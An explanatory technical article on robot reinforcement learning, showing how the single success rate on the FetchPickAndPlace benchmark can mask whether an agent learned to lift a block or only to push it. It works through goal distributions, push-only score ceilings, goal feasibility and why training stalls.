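# How an average success rate can hide what a robot has learned: the pick-and-place test

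## The pick-and-place test and how its success rate is computed

Pick-and-place is a basic robotics task in which a robot arm grasps an object and moves it to a given position. Researchers who study robot learning often run the task in simulation. In one standard version, FetchPickAndPlace, a simulated arm moves a block to a target on a table or in the air above it. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced this version as part of a suite of test tasks developed at OpenAI. Newer research software, such as galilai-group's *Gymnasium Robotics*, still includes it.

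Researchers usually summarize performance on the task with one number, the share of randomly drawn targets that the robot reaches. Suppose this number climbs during training and then flattens near 50 percent. The curve alone doesn't show what the robot can do. It may reach any target about half the time, or it may be able to push the block anywhere on the table but never have learned to lift it, which would give a similar score because about half of the targets lie on the table.

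### Agents, goals and rewards

In this test, a program called an agent chooses the robot's actions. It improves by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions. A goal-conditioned agent's policy also takes the desired outcome as an input, so one policy serves many goals. Here the goal is a point in space where the agent has to bring the block.

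An episode is one attempt. The simulator puts the robot and the block in their starting positions, draws a goal, and lets the agent act until time runs out. The goal distribution is the rule for drawing random goals, in training or in testing. Other parts of training are random too, such as the actions an agent tries while exploring. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator. In two training runs with identical code but different seeds, the agents get different goals and try different actions, so they can end up with different skills.

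Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API* documents the software interface for such tasks. The agent receives an observation of the robot and its surroundings, the desired goal, and the achieved goal, which in pick-and-place is the block's current position. The interface also lets a program recompute the reward for a different goal. Hindsight relabelling, a training method that treats the position actually reached as if it had been the goal, depends on this feature.

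The reward in the standard test is sparse, meaning that it marks only success or failure and gives no credit for getting closer. At every step the agent receives 0 if the block is at the target and −1 otherwise. "At the target" has an exact meaning. If the block is at (x, y, z) and the target at (x\*, y\*, z\*), the step counts as a success when

√[(x − x\*)² + (y − y\*)² + (z − z\*)²] < 0.05 m.

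This 5 cm limit is the tolerance. Horizontal and vertical errors both count toward it, so a block that sits 3 cm too low can be at most about 4 cm off to the side. The reward is sparse by default, but in a dense version the agent receives the negative of the distance at each step.

### The robot, the block and the clock

The robot is a simulated Fetch Mobile Manipulator with a fixed base, a seven-joint arm and a gripper with two parallel fingers. Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place*, the task's current documentation, defines an action as four numbers between −1 and 1. Three move the gripper along the x, y and z axes, and the fourth opens or closes the fingers. The physics engine, MuJoCo, computes the joint angles that produce the movement, so the agent doesn't have to learn to coordinate the joints. It must still learn to bring the open fingers around the block, close them, and keep them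 closed while moving.

The observation contains 25 numbers, including the positions of the gripper and the block, the block's rotation, the opening of the fingers and velocities. Three more numbers give the target position. The agent acts 25 times a second, and an episode lasts 50 actions by default, or two seconds of simulated time. Reaching the target does not end the episode. The Farama Foundation calls the task "continuing", meaning that the robot should bring the block to the target and then keep it there.

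Each episode starts with the gripper 13.5 cm above the block's resting height. The simulator places the block on the table at a random offset of up to 15 cm from the gripper along each horizontal axis, and redraws the offset until the horizontal distance between them is more than 10 cm. There is no minimum distance between the block and the target, so in a few episodes the block starts within tolerance of the target.

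The same suite includes a pushing test, FetchPush, which has the same 5 cm tolerance but keeps the gripper's fingers locked and places every target on the table. The pick-and-place test unlocks the fingers and allows targets in the air. These two settings account for most of the difference between the tasks in the copy of the code that Lin, Baweja and colleagues (2019) published as *auxiliary tasks rl*. An agent in the pick-and-place test can still push the object, and pushing is enough when the target is on the table.

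### How the simulator draws a target

The procedure for drawing a target has three steps:

1. Take the gripper's starting position and add a random offset along each horizontal axis, with every value between −15 cm and +15 cm equally likely. The target now lies somewhere over a square with sides of 30 cm.
2. Set the target's height to that of the block resting on the table, which is 0.42 m in the simulator's coordinates.
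3. Flip a fair coin. On one outcome, leave the target where it is. On the other, add a random height, with every value between 0 and 45 cm equally likely.

A target at the block's resting height is a table goal, and a target with any added height, however small, is a raised goal.

Farama Foundation's documentation gives the range of target heights, 0 to 45 cm, but omits the coin flip. A reader who took this literally would conclude that every target gets a random height, which would put only one target in nine within 5 cm of the block's resting height. More than half are that close because of the flip, so an evaluator who relied on the documentation alone would badly underestimate how often an agent can succeed by pushing the block.

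Evidence for the flip comes from code that other programmers adapted from the original. The tutorial *Training a Fetch Robot. Part 2* reproduces the function that draws targets, which picks a random number between 0 and 1 and adds height only if the number is below 0.5. The tutorial's settings never activate that line, because its exercise has the robot reach for a point without moving any object. *MaMiC* (2019), a paper on training robots with graded sequences of tasks, describes a sampling strategy for pick-and-place with the same odds, a probability of 0.5 each for on the table and in the air. Neither source shows what a particular installed version does. One can check this by reading the goal-drawing function in the installed copy of fetch_env.py, or by drawing a few thousand targets and counting how many sit at exactly the block's resting height, which should be about half.

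Plappert and colleagues explain in a footnote that they mix the two kinds of target to help with training. In earlier experiments, training on this task had relied on starting some episodes with the block already in the gripper. They found that this was unnecessary if the target was sometimes in the air and sometimes on the table, so they stopped doing it. That the mixture helps with training doesn't show that an equal mix of easy and hard targets makes a good test.

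Other experiments distribute the targets differently. *MaMiC* also describes a strategy that draws targets in the air at random, with no special share for the table. *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (2019) uses a modified FetchPickAndPlace in which the block starts somewhere on a line to one side of the gripper and the target lies on a parallel line on the other side, always 45 cm up, so the robot has to lift the block in every episode. Results under the name FetchPickAndPlace can therefore come from quite different tests, and a reader has to look up the goal distribution before comparing two scores.

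### How the 2018 benchmark scored agents

Plappert and colleagues tested the learning algorithm DDPG with and without hindsight relabelling, and with sparse and dense rewards. For pick-and-place, they trained each agent for 50 epochs of 1,900 episodes, a total of about 4.75 million actions split across 19 parallel processes called workers.

After every epoch, each worker ran 10 test episodes, for a total of 190 per test. The agent acted deterministically in these episodes, always taking the action its policy recommended. During training it also explored at random, including by taking a completely random action with probability 0.3, so a success rate measured during training would have reflected that noise as well as the agent's skill. The success rate of one training run at one epoch was the average over the 190 test episodes.

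They repeated each experiment with 5 seeds and plotted the median of the five success rates, with the interquartile range (roughly, the spread of the middle half of the scores) as a shaded band. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, the post that announced the tasks, presents its results in the same form. The curves do not separate table goals from raised goals. Taking the median across seeds removes more detail. If three runs stalled at 50 percent and two reached 95, the median would be 50. The band would widen, but it would not show what either group of runs had learned.

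The 2018 report does not specify which of an episode's 50 steps count toward success. The choice can affect the score because the block may be within tolerance at some steps and outside it at others. Plappert and colleagues released their implementation in OpenAI Baselines, a public collection of learning algorithms. Zhao (2018) later published code that builds on Baselines and records success after every action, but uses only the value from the last step of the episode. The original very probably worked the same way. Last-step scoring also suits the task, since the robot is supposed to keep the block in place.

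The alternative is to count an episode as a success if the block came within tolerance at any step. This score can never be lower than the last-step score, and it can be much higher. An episode would pass if the block slid across a table goal and stopped 10 cm beyond it, or if the robot lifted the block to the target and then dropped it. If the target starts next to the block, the robot could pass at the first step and then knock the block away. Two laboratories testing the same agent on the same targets could publish different success rates only because they used different rules, so a report should state which rule it uses.

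Last-step scoring also has a weakness because it only considers where the block is at one instant. A block passing through the target at step 50 counts as a success, even though it would have left a moment later. An evaluator who cares about holding the block can require success over, say, the last ten steps.

### The success rate as a weighted average

The aggregate success rate is the share of all test episodes that succeed. To see what goes into it, divide the goals into goal types, groups of goals that call for the same skill. Let w₁ be the probability that the simulator draws a goal of the first type and p₁ the agent's success rate on goals of that type, and so on for the others. The expected aggregate success rate S is then

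S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where the weights w add up to 1. The agent determines the success rates p, and whoever designed the goal distribution determines the weights.

As a first approximation, FetchPickAndPlace has two types, table goals and raised goals. The coin flip gives each a weight of one half:

S = ½ p(table) + ½ p(raised).

If S is 50 percent, the two success rates add up to 100 percent, but they could be 100 and 0, 50 and 50, or any other pair with that sum. Running more test episodes wouldn't show which pair is correct, because it only makes the estimate of S more precise.

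In an actual test, the weights are the shares of each goal type, which are set by chance. In an invented example of 190 episodes, 98 have table goals and 92 have raised goals. One agent succeeds on 85 of the table goals and 10 of the raised ones, or 87 and 11 percent. Another succeeds on 49 and 46, or 50 percent of each. Both succeed in 95 of the 190 episodes, so their published scores would be identical. Anyone who had recorded the target's height for each episode could tell the two agents apart.

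Under the same formula, changing the goals can change an agent's score even if the agent stays the same. An idealised agent that succeeds on every table goal and no raised goal scores 50 percent under the standard distribution. It would score 100 percent if all the goals lay on the table, as they do in FetchPush, and zero if they were all 45 cm up, as in *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation*.

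That agent is slightly unrealistic because some raised goals do not require lifting. The added height can be as little as a centimetre or two, and a block on the table directly below such a target is already within the 5 cm tolerance. A target becomes a lifting goal, one that no block resting on the table can satisfy, only when the added height reaches 5 cm. A push-only agent, which can move the block anywhere on the table but never lifts it, therefore has a score ceiling (the highest aggregate success rate its skills allow) somewhat above 50 percent.

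## What score each partial skill would earn

An evaluator can compute this ceiling exactly before running any test by imagining an agent with only one skill and adding up the probabilities of all the targets that skill would reach. These scores are idealised values based on the rule for drawing targets, and a trained agent's results will deviate from them.

### An agent that does nothing

An agent that never moves succeeds only if the block starts within 5 cm of the target. For a table goal, the target can be anywhere in a square of 900 cm², and a circle of radius 5 cm around the block covers about 79 cm². If the whole circle always lay inside the square, the agent would succeed 8.7 percent of the time. But the block always starts more than 10 cm from the centre of the square, often so close to an edge that part of the circle lies outside, which lowers the rate to 6.9 percent.

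For raised goals the rate is about 0.5 percent, because the target must also be less than 5 cm up. Averaging the two rates gives 3.7 percent, or about 7 successes in a test of 190 episodes. A score of 4 percent early in training is therefore no evidence of skill. An agent can also score lower, for example if it has learned just enough to knock the block away from targets that the block started next to.

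Running the do-nothing agent is a quick way to check the simulator. Its success rate over 5,000 episodes should be within about half a percentage point of 3.7 percent. If the installed version gave every target a random height, with no coin flip, the rate would be about 0.5 percent. A different starting position for the gripper or the block could also change the rate. According to the version history in *Push*, the Farama Foundation's documentation of the pushing test, the starting states of the Fetch tasks did not match their description until a recent correction.

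### A push-only agent

A perfect push-only agent reaches every table goal and also the raised goals less than 5 cm up, which make up 5/45, or one ninth, of all raised goals. The score ceiling is

½ + ½ × 1/9 = 5/9, or about 56 percent.

The other 4/9 of all goals, about 44 percent, are lifting goals. Half of all goals are raised, but some of those don't require lifting.

The calculation assumes that the agent can put the block exactly where it wants, but less precision makes little difference to the score. A pusher that always stops 3 cm short of the right spot still reaches all table goals and goals raised by up to 4 cm, so it scores 54 percent.

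Suppose a more realistic pusher succeeds on 90 percent of the goals that pushing can reach, whether they are on the table or slightly above it. Its score is then 0.9 × 5/9, or 50 percent. Splitting the goals by the coin flip gives 90 percent success on table goals and 10 percent on raised goals. The agent never lifts the block, and all of its successes on raised goals come from targets less than 5 cm up. But an evaluator who saw only these two numbers might think that it had begun to lift the block and managed it one time in ten.

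The ceiling also helps with reading scores above 50 percent. Let q be the success rate on goals that pushing can reach and l the success rate on lifting goals. The expected score is

S = (5/9)q + (4/9)l.

Since q can't exceed 1, l must be at least (9S − 5)/4. An agent with a true success rate of 60 percent therefore reaches at least 10 percent of the lifting goals, and one with 80 percent reaches at least 55 percent. Below 56 percent the formula gives no useful bound, because pushing alone could account for the whole score.

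This reasoning applies to the long-run success rate, but the result of a single test can differ from it. In 190 episodes, the share of goals that pushing can reach will usually fall between 48 and 63 percent, so a robot that pushes perfectly but never lifts anything could score 60 percent by chance.

### The same skill in other tests

Many goal samplers work like the Fetch one, with a share t of goals on the table and the rest at heights spread evenly between 0 and H. If the tolerance is ε and smaller than H, the push-only ceiling is

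C = t + (1 − t) × ε/H.

All three quantities are settings of the test, and some are easy to change. *Open-Source Reinforcement Learning Environments Implemented in MuJoCo with Franka Manipulator* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds the pick-and-place task for a different arm, makes the probability of a table-level target adjustable, and notes that such targets help training converge. With the Fetch heights and tolerance, raising this probability, t, from 0.5 to 0.8 would lift the push-only ceiling from 56 to 82 percent, and setting t to zero would lower the ceiling to 11 percent.

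The score depends on the t used in testing, which may differ from the t used in training. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *An Open-Source Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning Environment for Robotic Manipulation with Pybullet*, rebuilt the Fetch tasks in another physics engine and write that "in training" goals appear on the table or in the air with equal probability. This further supports the coin flip, but their test episodes may have used different odds.

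PickCube, a task in the simulation package ManiSkill, gives every target a random height instead of using a coin flip. In *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, the height ranges from 0 to 30 cm above the resting cube, and the default tolerance is 2.5 cm. A push-only agent can therefore reach 2.5/30 of the targets, or about 8 percent. The robot must also be almost still for the episode to count, but it doesn't have to be holding the cube, so a pusher that stops in time succeeds in about 8 percent of episodes. An agent that does nothing would succeed about once in 400 episodes. Each robot has its own configured tolerance and maximum height, so an evaluator should check them before using the 8 percent figure.

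The tolerance is also 5 cm in panda-gym, a set of tasks for the Franka Emika Panda arm. Gallouédec, Cazin and colleagues (2021) say the pick-and-place targets are drawn from a volume of 30 × 30 × 20 cm above the table, and they don't mention a separate share of targets on the table. If there is none, and the volume begins at the cube's resting height, the ceiling is 5/20, or 25 percent. If the code moves some targets down to the table, the ceiling is higher. The table below shows the result for a 30 percent share as an example.

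| Test | Goals on the table | Height of the other goals | Tolerance | Push-only ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FetchPush | all | – | 5 cm | 100% |
| FetchPickAndPlace | 50% | 0–45 cm | 5 cm | 56% |
| panda-gym pick and place, assuming 30% table goals | 30% | 0–20 cm | 5 cm | 47.5% |
| panda-gym pick and place, assuming no separate table goals | none | 0–20 cm | 5 cm | 25% |
| ManiSkill PickCube | none | 0–30 cm | 2.5 cm | 8% |
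| FetchPickAndPlace as modified in *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* | none | always 45 cm | 5 cm | 0% |

A low score on PickCube and a perfect one on FetchPush could therefore come from equally good pushers.

### What "about 50%" means in panda-gym

Gallouédec and colleagues trained agents on the panda-gym tasks with three learning algorithms, all with hindsight relabelling. They ran each experiment with 21 seeds and measured the success rate over 80 test episodes at regular intervals. With DDPG, the algorithm from the 2018 Fetch experiments, the success rate reached 100 percent on the pushing task after about 30,000 time steps and "about 50%" on pick-and-place after 1.6 million.

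Whether a score of about 50 percent shows that these agents had learned to lift depends on the share of goals placed separately on the table, which the paper doesn't give. If that share were zero, pushing could earn at most 25 percent, and a score of 50 percent would mean that the agent reached at least a third of the lifting goals. If it were 30 percent, a perfect pusher would score 47.5 percent, which is hard to tell apart from "about 50%". If it were one third, a perfect pusher would score exactly 50 percent without lifting anything.

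The same algorithm quickly learned to push a cube to a target with this arm, which makes the second interpretation plausible. This isn't proof, because the pushing task keeps the gripper closed, and an agent that can open and close its gripper may learn something else. The paper's still images of trained policies can show that a policy lifted the cube in one episode, but not how often it does so.

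Checking PandaPickAndPlace-v1, the version used for the experiment, in the same way as the Fetch test would establish the share of table goals and therefore the ceiling. If the ceiling turned out to be 47.5 percent, telling whether the agents could lift would still require success rates broken down by height.

DDPG also reached about 50 percent on panda-gym's sliding task, in which the robot strikes a puck toward a target on the table. All of those targets are at table height and the gripper is closed, so a missing lifting skill can't explain the score. An evaluator should check that different goals require different skills before attributing a plateau near 50 percent to a missing skill.

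### Goals the agent misses and goals no agent could reach

Calling the lifting goals "unreachable" for a push-only agent is ambiguous. It can mean that the agent's current policy never reaches them, which more or better training might change. It can also mean that the goals are infeasible: no policy could reach them with this robot, from this starting position and in the time allowed, so training can't help. If a score is stuck at 50 percent, the evaluator should look at the training if the agent hasn't learned to lift, but fix the test if half of the goals are infeasible.

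Robotics papers also use "unreachable" for places the arm can't extend to, but a goal there may still be feasible. In Plappert and colleagues' FetchSlide task, the target is outside the robot's reach by design. The robot has to hit a puck hard enough that it slides to the target and stops.

Xu and colleagues built a similar sliding task, on which their best agents levelled off at around 80 percent success. They point out that targets can fall outside the arm's reach, which makes it hard to keep adjusting the puck's position. This helps explain why the task is difficult, but it doesn't establish that the other 20 percent of goals were impossible. The agents may have hit the puck too hard or too softly.

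Feasibility also depends on the time limit. A target that the robot can't reach in 50 actions may be easy to reach in 100. The Farama Foundation's documentation explains how to change the limit when creating the simulation. If a capable agent fails at the standard limit but succeeds with a longer one, it failed because it ran out of time.

One should judge a goal's feasibility as of the start of the episode. If an agent knocks the block off the table in the first half second, the goal may become unreachable, but the agent caused this, so the failure should count against it.

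### Testing feasibility with a second agent

The practical way to tell the two cases apart is to give the same goals to an agent that is known to lift. This reference agent can be a scripted controller, a program with hand-written steps and no learning. For pick-and-place, the steps are:

1. Open the fingers and move the gripper to a point above the block.
2. Lower the gripper until the fingers are on either side of the block.
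3. Close the fingers.
4. Move the gripper so that the block travels to the target, and hold it there until the episode ends.

The simulator supplies the positions of the gripper, the block and the target, so the script doesn't need to find the block with a camera.

For a fair comparison, the scripted reference agent and the agent under test should begin each episode with the block and the target in the same places. The evaluator can arrange this by resetting the simulator with the same seed and then checking the recorded positions. The script must also use the same four-number actions and the same time limit. A success with direct control of the joints, or with twice the time, would only show that the goal is feasible under easier rules.

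If the reference agent reaches, even once, a goal that the tested agent missed, the goal was feasible and the tested agent's policy was at fault. If both fail, we still don't know whether the goal was feasible, because the reference agent may have its own weaknesses. For example, a script that always approaches from directly above could fail whenever the block lies at an awkward angle to the fingers.

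*AeroManip-VLA* (2026), a paper on flying robots that pick up and place objects, reports that its expert policy failed to pick up sugar boxes in 50 percent of test episodes, while a policy trained by imitation failed in 36 percent. If both faced the same starting positions, then in at least 14 percent of all episodes the imitator succeeded and the expert failed. An evaluator who relied on the expert alone to judge which episodes were feasible would have wrongly ruled those out.

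A trained agent can serve as the reference instead of a script. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user hhmm1122 reports in *SAC + HER on FetchPickAndPlace-v4* a success rate of 100 percent on the Fetch task over at least 30 episodes. The agent learned from sparse rewards with hindsight relabelling and an algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC). It must be able to lift, because a perfect push-only agent would have less than a one in 40 million chance of succeeding in 30 random episodes in a row. Its average reward per episode was about −9.7. Each step with the block out of place earns −1, so the block was out of place for only about 10 of the 50 steps on average, which suggests that the time limit is generous.

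Thirty successes show that the Fetch robot can generally reach raised targets, which is what an evaluator needs to know about a plateau near 50 percent. They don't prove that every goal is feasible. If 5 percent of the goals were infeasible, a perfect agent would have about a one in five chance of succeeding in all 30 episodes. Xu and colleagues also obtained success rates close to 100 percent on their version of pick-and-place, with SAC and a related algorithm called TQC, but they used the Franka arm and only 15 episodes per evaluation.

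Stable-Baselines3's *TQC Agent playing PandaPickAndPlace-v1* provides a downloadable trained agent for panda-gym and the commands to run it. The agent was trained with a wrapper, which is code that changes what the agent observes, so the evaluator has to apply the same wrapper in the test. The task version should also match, because an expert trained on one set of goals may fail on another for reasons unrelated to feasibility.

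### How infeasible goals lower the ceiling

If a share u of the goals is infeasible, even a perfect agent can't score above 1 − u. Suppose the Fetch test used a shorter arm that could raise the block at most 35 cm above its resting height. With a tolerance of 5 cm, it could still satisfy targets up to 40 cm. Targets between 40 and 45 cm would be infeasible. These make up one ninth of the raised goals, or 5.6 percent of all goals, so the best possible score would be about 94 percent. The best push-only score would stay at 56 percent, because a pusher already misses all of the infeasible goals.

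An agent that levelled off at 94 percent on this test would have nothing left to learn, because the other goals are infeasible, but its curve would look like that of an agent with a small remaining weakness. The more goals are infeasible, the more the success rate understates the agent's skill. If a fifth of the goals in a test were infeasible, an agent scoring 60 percent would be reaching three quarters of the feasible ones.

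To correct for this, it is safer to exclude a goal only for a reason that doesn't depend on a particular agent, such as the target being inside a solid object. Dropping every goal that the reference agent fails on would probably remove some that are feasible but hard, and that would inflate the score of any agent that shares the reference agent's weaknesses.

A test designer can also screen the goals in advance. Max Planck Institute's *Source code for rrc_simulation.tasks.move_cube*, written for a robotics competition called the Real Robot Challenge, includes a check that rejects invalid goals and puts goals on the table and goals in the air at separate difficulty levels. An agent that can only push would do well at the table level and fail almost completely in the air, so a reader could tell from the scores that it can't lift.

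## Why training can stop at pushing

The Fetch robot can lift the block to raised targets, so an agent that only pushes has missed a skill it could have learned. A likely reason is that the agent learns from its own attempts, and its early attempts contain many accidental pushes but almost no accidental lifts.

### What random movements do to the block

The gripper can push the block just by hitting it, but random actions will rarely lift it, because lifting requires the agent to complete every step of a grasp in the right order.

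In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) recorded 5,000 episodes of random actions in FetchPickAndPlace. The gripper was close enough to affect the block in only 3.3 percent of the 250,000 steps, and the robot never moved the block through the air. This result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one lift in 1,700 episodes, so a random lift could still happen, but an agent may have to wait a long time for one.

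### Replaying an episode with a different goal

With a sparse reward, an episode that misses its target earns −1 at every step, so the agent cannot tell its better actions from its worse ones. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced hindsight relabelling to get around this problem.

This invented episode illustrates how it works. Positions are in centimetres from the point on the table below the gripper's starting position, and a height of zero means the block is resting on the table.

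1. The block starts at (12, 0, 0), and the simulator draws a target at (−5, 8, 30), which is 30 cm up.
2. At step 21 the gripper hits the block, which slides 6 cm and stops at (12, 6, 0).
3. The block is now about 35 cm from the target. All 50 steps earn −1, for a total of −50.
4. The learning algorithm stores the episode in its memory, along with a copy in which the target is (12, 6, 0), the place where the block ended up.
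5. It recomputes the rewards for the copy. During the first 20 steps the block was 6 cm from the new target, so these steps still earn −1. From step 21 on it was within the 5 cm tolerance, so the other 30 steps earn 0. The total is −20.

The copy is a valid example because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the block responds to them. It shows the agent a way to move the block from (12, 0, 0) to (12, 6, 0).

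DDPG, the algorithm that Andrychowicz and colleagues used, learns from such examples with two neural networks. The policy chooses actions, and the critic estimates the future reward for a given situation, action and goal. The algorithm adjusts the policy toward actions with high estimates. After enough relabelled pushes, the critic gives higher estimates to actions that move the block toward a goal on the table. Neural networks generalize to similar inputs, so this also works for table goals that the agent has never reached.

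The agent learns nothing from the same episode about reaching a target 30 cm up. Every stored example with such a goal has a reward of −1, so the critic can't learn which actions are better. Relabelling doesn't help, because the new goals are always places where the block has been. A sliding block stays at table height, and the centre of a 5 cm block rises only about 1 cm when the block rolls over an edge. Until the robot lifts the block, no relabelled goal is properly in the air, and the agent has no successful example for a lifting goal.

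Andrychowicz and colleagues describe relabelling as an implicit curriculum because the replayed goals start with ones a random agent can reach and get harder as the agent improves. This suits pushing, where a short push can lead to a slightly longer one. Lifting has no such small steps, since a gripper that almost closes around the block leaves it on the table.

How much the robot gains from a first, accidental lift depends on how the algorithm picks the new goals. The simplest rule uses the block's final position. If the robot lifts the block 12 cm and drops it, that position is on the table, so the relabelled copy has no goal in the air. Another rule uses the block's position at random later moments in the same episode, so some of the new goals would lie along its path through the air. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared these rules and found that both solved pick-and-place almost perfectly.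 But they began half of the training episodes with the block already in the gripper, so their comparison doesn't show which rule makes better use of a rare first lift.

A robot can also learn the task without relabelling. *Fetch Robot*, an undated blog post, describes training this way with two common algorithms, SAC and PPO. Neither solved pick-and-place with a sparse reward in 100,000 episodes, but SAC solved it with the dense reward. When the reward also included the distance between gripper and block, SAC got stuck keeping the gripper near the block, so training can stop even before pushing. The experiments were untuned, with three runs each, and the post reports average rewards without separating table goals from raised ones.

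### How table goals entered the test

In the 2017 version of pick-and-place, Andrychowicz and colleagues placed every target 10 to 45 cm above the table to force the robot to grasp the block. They counted an episode as a success if the block ended within 7 cm of the target, so an agent that only pushed the block would have scored zero.

At first they couldn't train any policy on this task, so they recorded a single simulator state in which the gripper was holding the block and started half of the training episodes from it. In those episodes the agent only had to keep its fingers closed and move, so relabelling could produce goals in the air from the beginning. With this help, DDPG with relabelling solved the task almost perfectly, while DDPG without relabelling failed. One of the trained policies succeeded in two of five trials on a physical Fetch robot, and in all five after the team retrained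 it with noisy observations.

They later found that they didn't need the recorded state if they mixed table goals with raised ones, and Plappert and colleagues adopted the mixture for the 2018 benchmark. This raised the highest success rate an agent could reach by pushing alone from zero to 56 percent. A score of 50 percent on the 2017 test would therefore have proved that an agent could lift the block, but on the 2018 test an agent could get that score without lifting it.

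Researchers could get the training benefit without this ambiguity by training an agent on the mixture and then testing it on lifting goals alone.

### Why the mixture might help

An ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one ingredient of a method, could show why the mixture helps, but neither OpenAI team published one comparing different shares of table goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the relabelling rule, the number of relabelled goals and the form of the reward, and tried training on a single goal. Plappert and colleagues varied only the use of relabelling and the form of the reward. The explanations below are therefore conjectures.

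One possibility is that table goals keep the gripper near the block. An agent that has learned to push will go to the block whenever the target is on the table. Because it also takes some random actions during training, it will occasionally close its fingers around the block. Data from Seitzer and colleagues fit this account. In episodes they collected while training an agent with relabelling, the gripper was close enough to affect the block in 45 percent of steps, compared with 3.3 percent for random actions. But they collected these episodes with the standard mixture of goals, so we don't know what the share would have been without table goals.

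*MaMiC* suggests a different explanation, a mismatch between the goals an agent learns from and the goals it has to pursue. Early in training, the relabelled goals all lie on the table. If the simulator only draws targets in the air, the policy has to pursue goals unlike any it has seen reached, and its behaviour may be close to useless. With the mixture, half the episodes have goals like those the agent has learned from. The paper found evidence of such a mismatch in harder versions of pushing and sliding, where the targets were always far from the object and agents trained with ordinary relabelling didn't even learn to reach the object. For pick-and-place, it only calls a similar mismatch "conceivable".

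Both explanations could be true. To test them, one could train agents with 0, 10, 25 or 50 percent of goals on the table, keep everything else the same, and record how often the gripper touches the block and when it first lifts it. Seitzer and colleagues built a variant with only 10 percent of goals on the table, but its table also rotates, so any difference in learning could come from the rotation.

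### Two methods from 2019 that put every target in the air

Two papers from 2019 revisited raised targets without starting any episodes with the block in the gripper. Both gave the agent easier practice goals and gradually moved them toward the real targets.

*MaMiC* uses a neural network to generate the practice goals. At first they resemble positions where the block ended up in earlier episodes. When the agent's success rate on them stays above a threshold for several epochs, the network starts producing goals more like the real targets. The paper plots success rates on pick-and-place for both this method and ordinary relabelling. It reports that its method learned an optimal policy, but the text gives no final percentages for either method.

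*Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* chooses practice goals from positions the block has already reached, favouring those that are close to a real target and that the critic rates as achievable. In pick-and-place, where all the real targets were 45 cm up, the practice goals first stayed near the block's starting position, then moved along the table to the area below the target, and finally rose into the air. The agent therefore learned to push before it learned to lift, even though pushing alone could never move the block to a real target.

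It isn't obvious how this method gets the robot to lift the block for the first time, since until then the block has only been on the table. In the Fetch tasks, the method adds random noise to the practice goals, which may help because it would put some of them above the table. The paper's ablations vary other settings, so they don't show whether the noise matters.

The paper compares its method with ordinary relabelling on eight robotics tasks, with 10 runs for each curve. Its method did substantially better on four tasks and about equally well on the others. Like *MaMiC*, the paper plots its pick-and-place results as a curve but doesn't give percentages in the text. Every success on that curve required a lift, though, so the curve is easier to interpret than one from the standard test.

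### Rewarding the agent for influencing the block

Seitzer and colleagues approached the shortage of early lifts more directly, by rewarding the agent for being in situations where its actions affect the block. They measure this influence in a state s as

C(s) = average over actions a of KL[ p(s′ | s, a) ‖ p(s′ | s) ].

Here s′ is the block's position one step later, and p is a probability distribution that a neural network predicts. The first distribution takes the robot's action into account, and the second averages over all the actions the robot could take. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. If the gripper is far away, the block stays put whatever the robot does, so the distributions are the same and C is zero. If the gripper is touching the block, some actions move it and others don't, so C is positive. If the gripper is holding the block, almost every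 movement carries it along, and C is larger still.

One experiment used this influence as the agent's only reward, without relabelling. After 2,000 episodes the agent had learned to grasp the block, lift it and hold it in the air. By comparison, Plappert and colleagues trained each of their agents on pick-and-place for 95,000 episodes. This is good evidence that the hard part of learning to lift is finding the first few grasps, and that an agent can find them quickly if its reward encourages it to look for them.

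Seitzer and colleagues then added the influence reward to the usual sparse reward and trained with relabelling. Averaged over 10 seeds, the agents reached a 60 percent success rate four times faster than agents without the influence reward. The team also used the measure to choose exploratory actions likely to affect the block and to replay episodes with a lot of influence more often. With all three uses combined, agents reached 95 percent in 3,000 episodes. An agent with that score must reach at least 89 percent of the lifting goals, even if it reaches every goal that pushing can reach.

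The 60 percent milestone is just above the push-only ceiling of 56 percent, so it may mark when the agents began to lift the block. If so, the fourfold speed-up mainly measures how much sooner lifting began. This is an inference from the goal distribution, because the paper reports only overall success rates and doesn't link the milestone to lifting. The milestone is also an average over seeds, so most of the agents might never have lifted the block. For example, the average would be 60 percent if eight agents scored 52 percent by pushing and two scored 92 percent.

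Ordinary relabelling can get past the ceiling too. Seitzer and colleagues took their training settings from *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* and note that DDPG reaches 90 percent on the standard test four times faster with them than with the 2018 benchmark's settings. The agent published by hhmm1122 trained for 1.5 million steps, or about 30,000 episodes of standard length, and succeeded in every test episode. So if the success rate flattens near 50 percent, the agent may not yet have come across its first useful lifts, and longer training or better settings may be enough to raise it.

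### Reported plateaus

Several researchers and programmers have described pick-and-place training runs that stalled. None of the reports discussed here gives separate success rates for table goals and raised goals, so none establishes that an agent had learned only to push.

The clearest description is in *Recent results*, an undated note by the developer of panda-gym about an early version of its pick-and-place task. The success rate rose faster than on the Fetch task at first, but it soon levelled off, and longer training didn't bring it close to 100 percent. The note suggests that the new physics engine may have made the task harder, for example through different friction. It also says that the gripping surfaces of the simulated fingers weren't quite parallel, which could have reduced their contact with the block to two narrow strips. Poor contact would interfere with lifting much more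 than with pushing, so this explanation fits an agent that had stopped at pushing, but it also fits one that lifted the block and often dropped it. The score of about 50 percent in the later panda-gym paper could also have come from either kind of agent.

*Hindsight Experience Replay with Kronecker Product Approximate Curvature* (2020) combined relabelling with a different method for updating the neural networks. On FetchPickAndPlace, the new method reached 40 percent within 150 epochs, while ordinary relabelling stayed below 10 percent. Both scores are under the push-only ceiling, so the new method may only have learned to push sooner. The paper's FetchPush results support this reading. On that task, the new method started learning within 50 epochs and ordinary relabelling only after about 200. The agents with ordinary relabelling therefore probably couldn't push yet at epoch 150, and the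 gap in scores may not reflect any difference in lifting.

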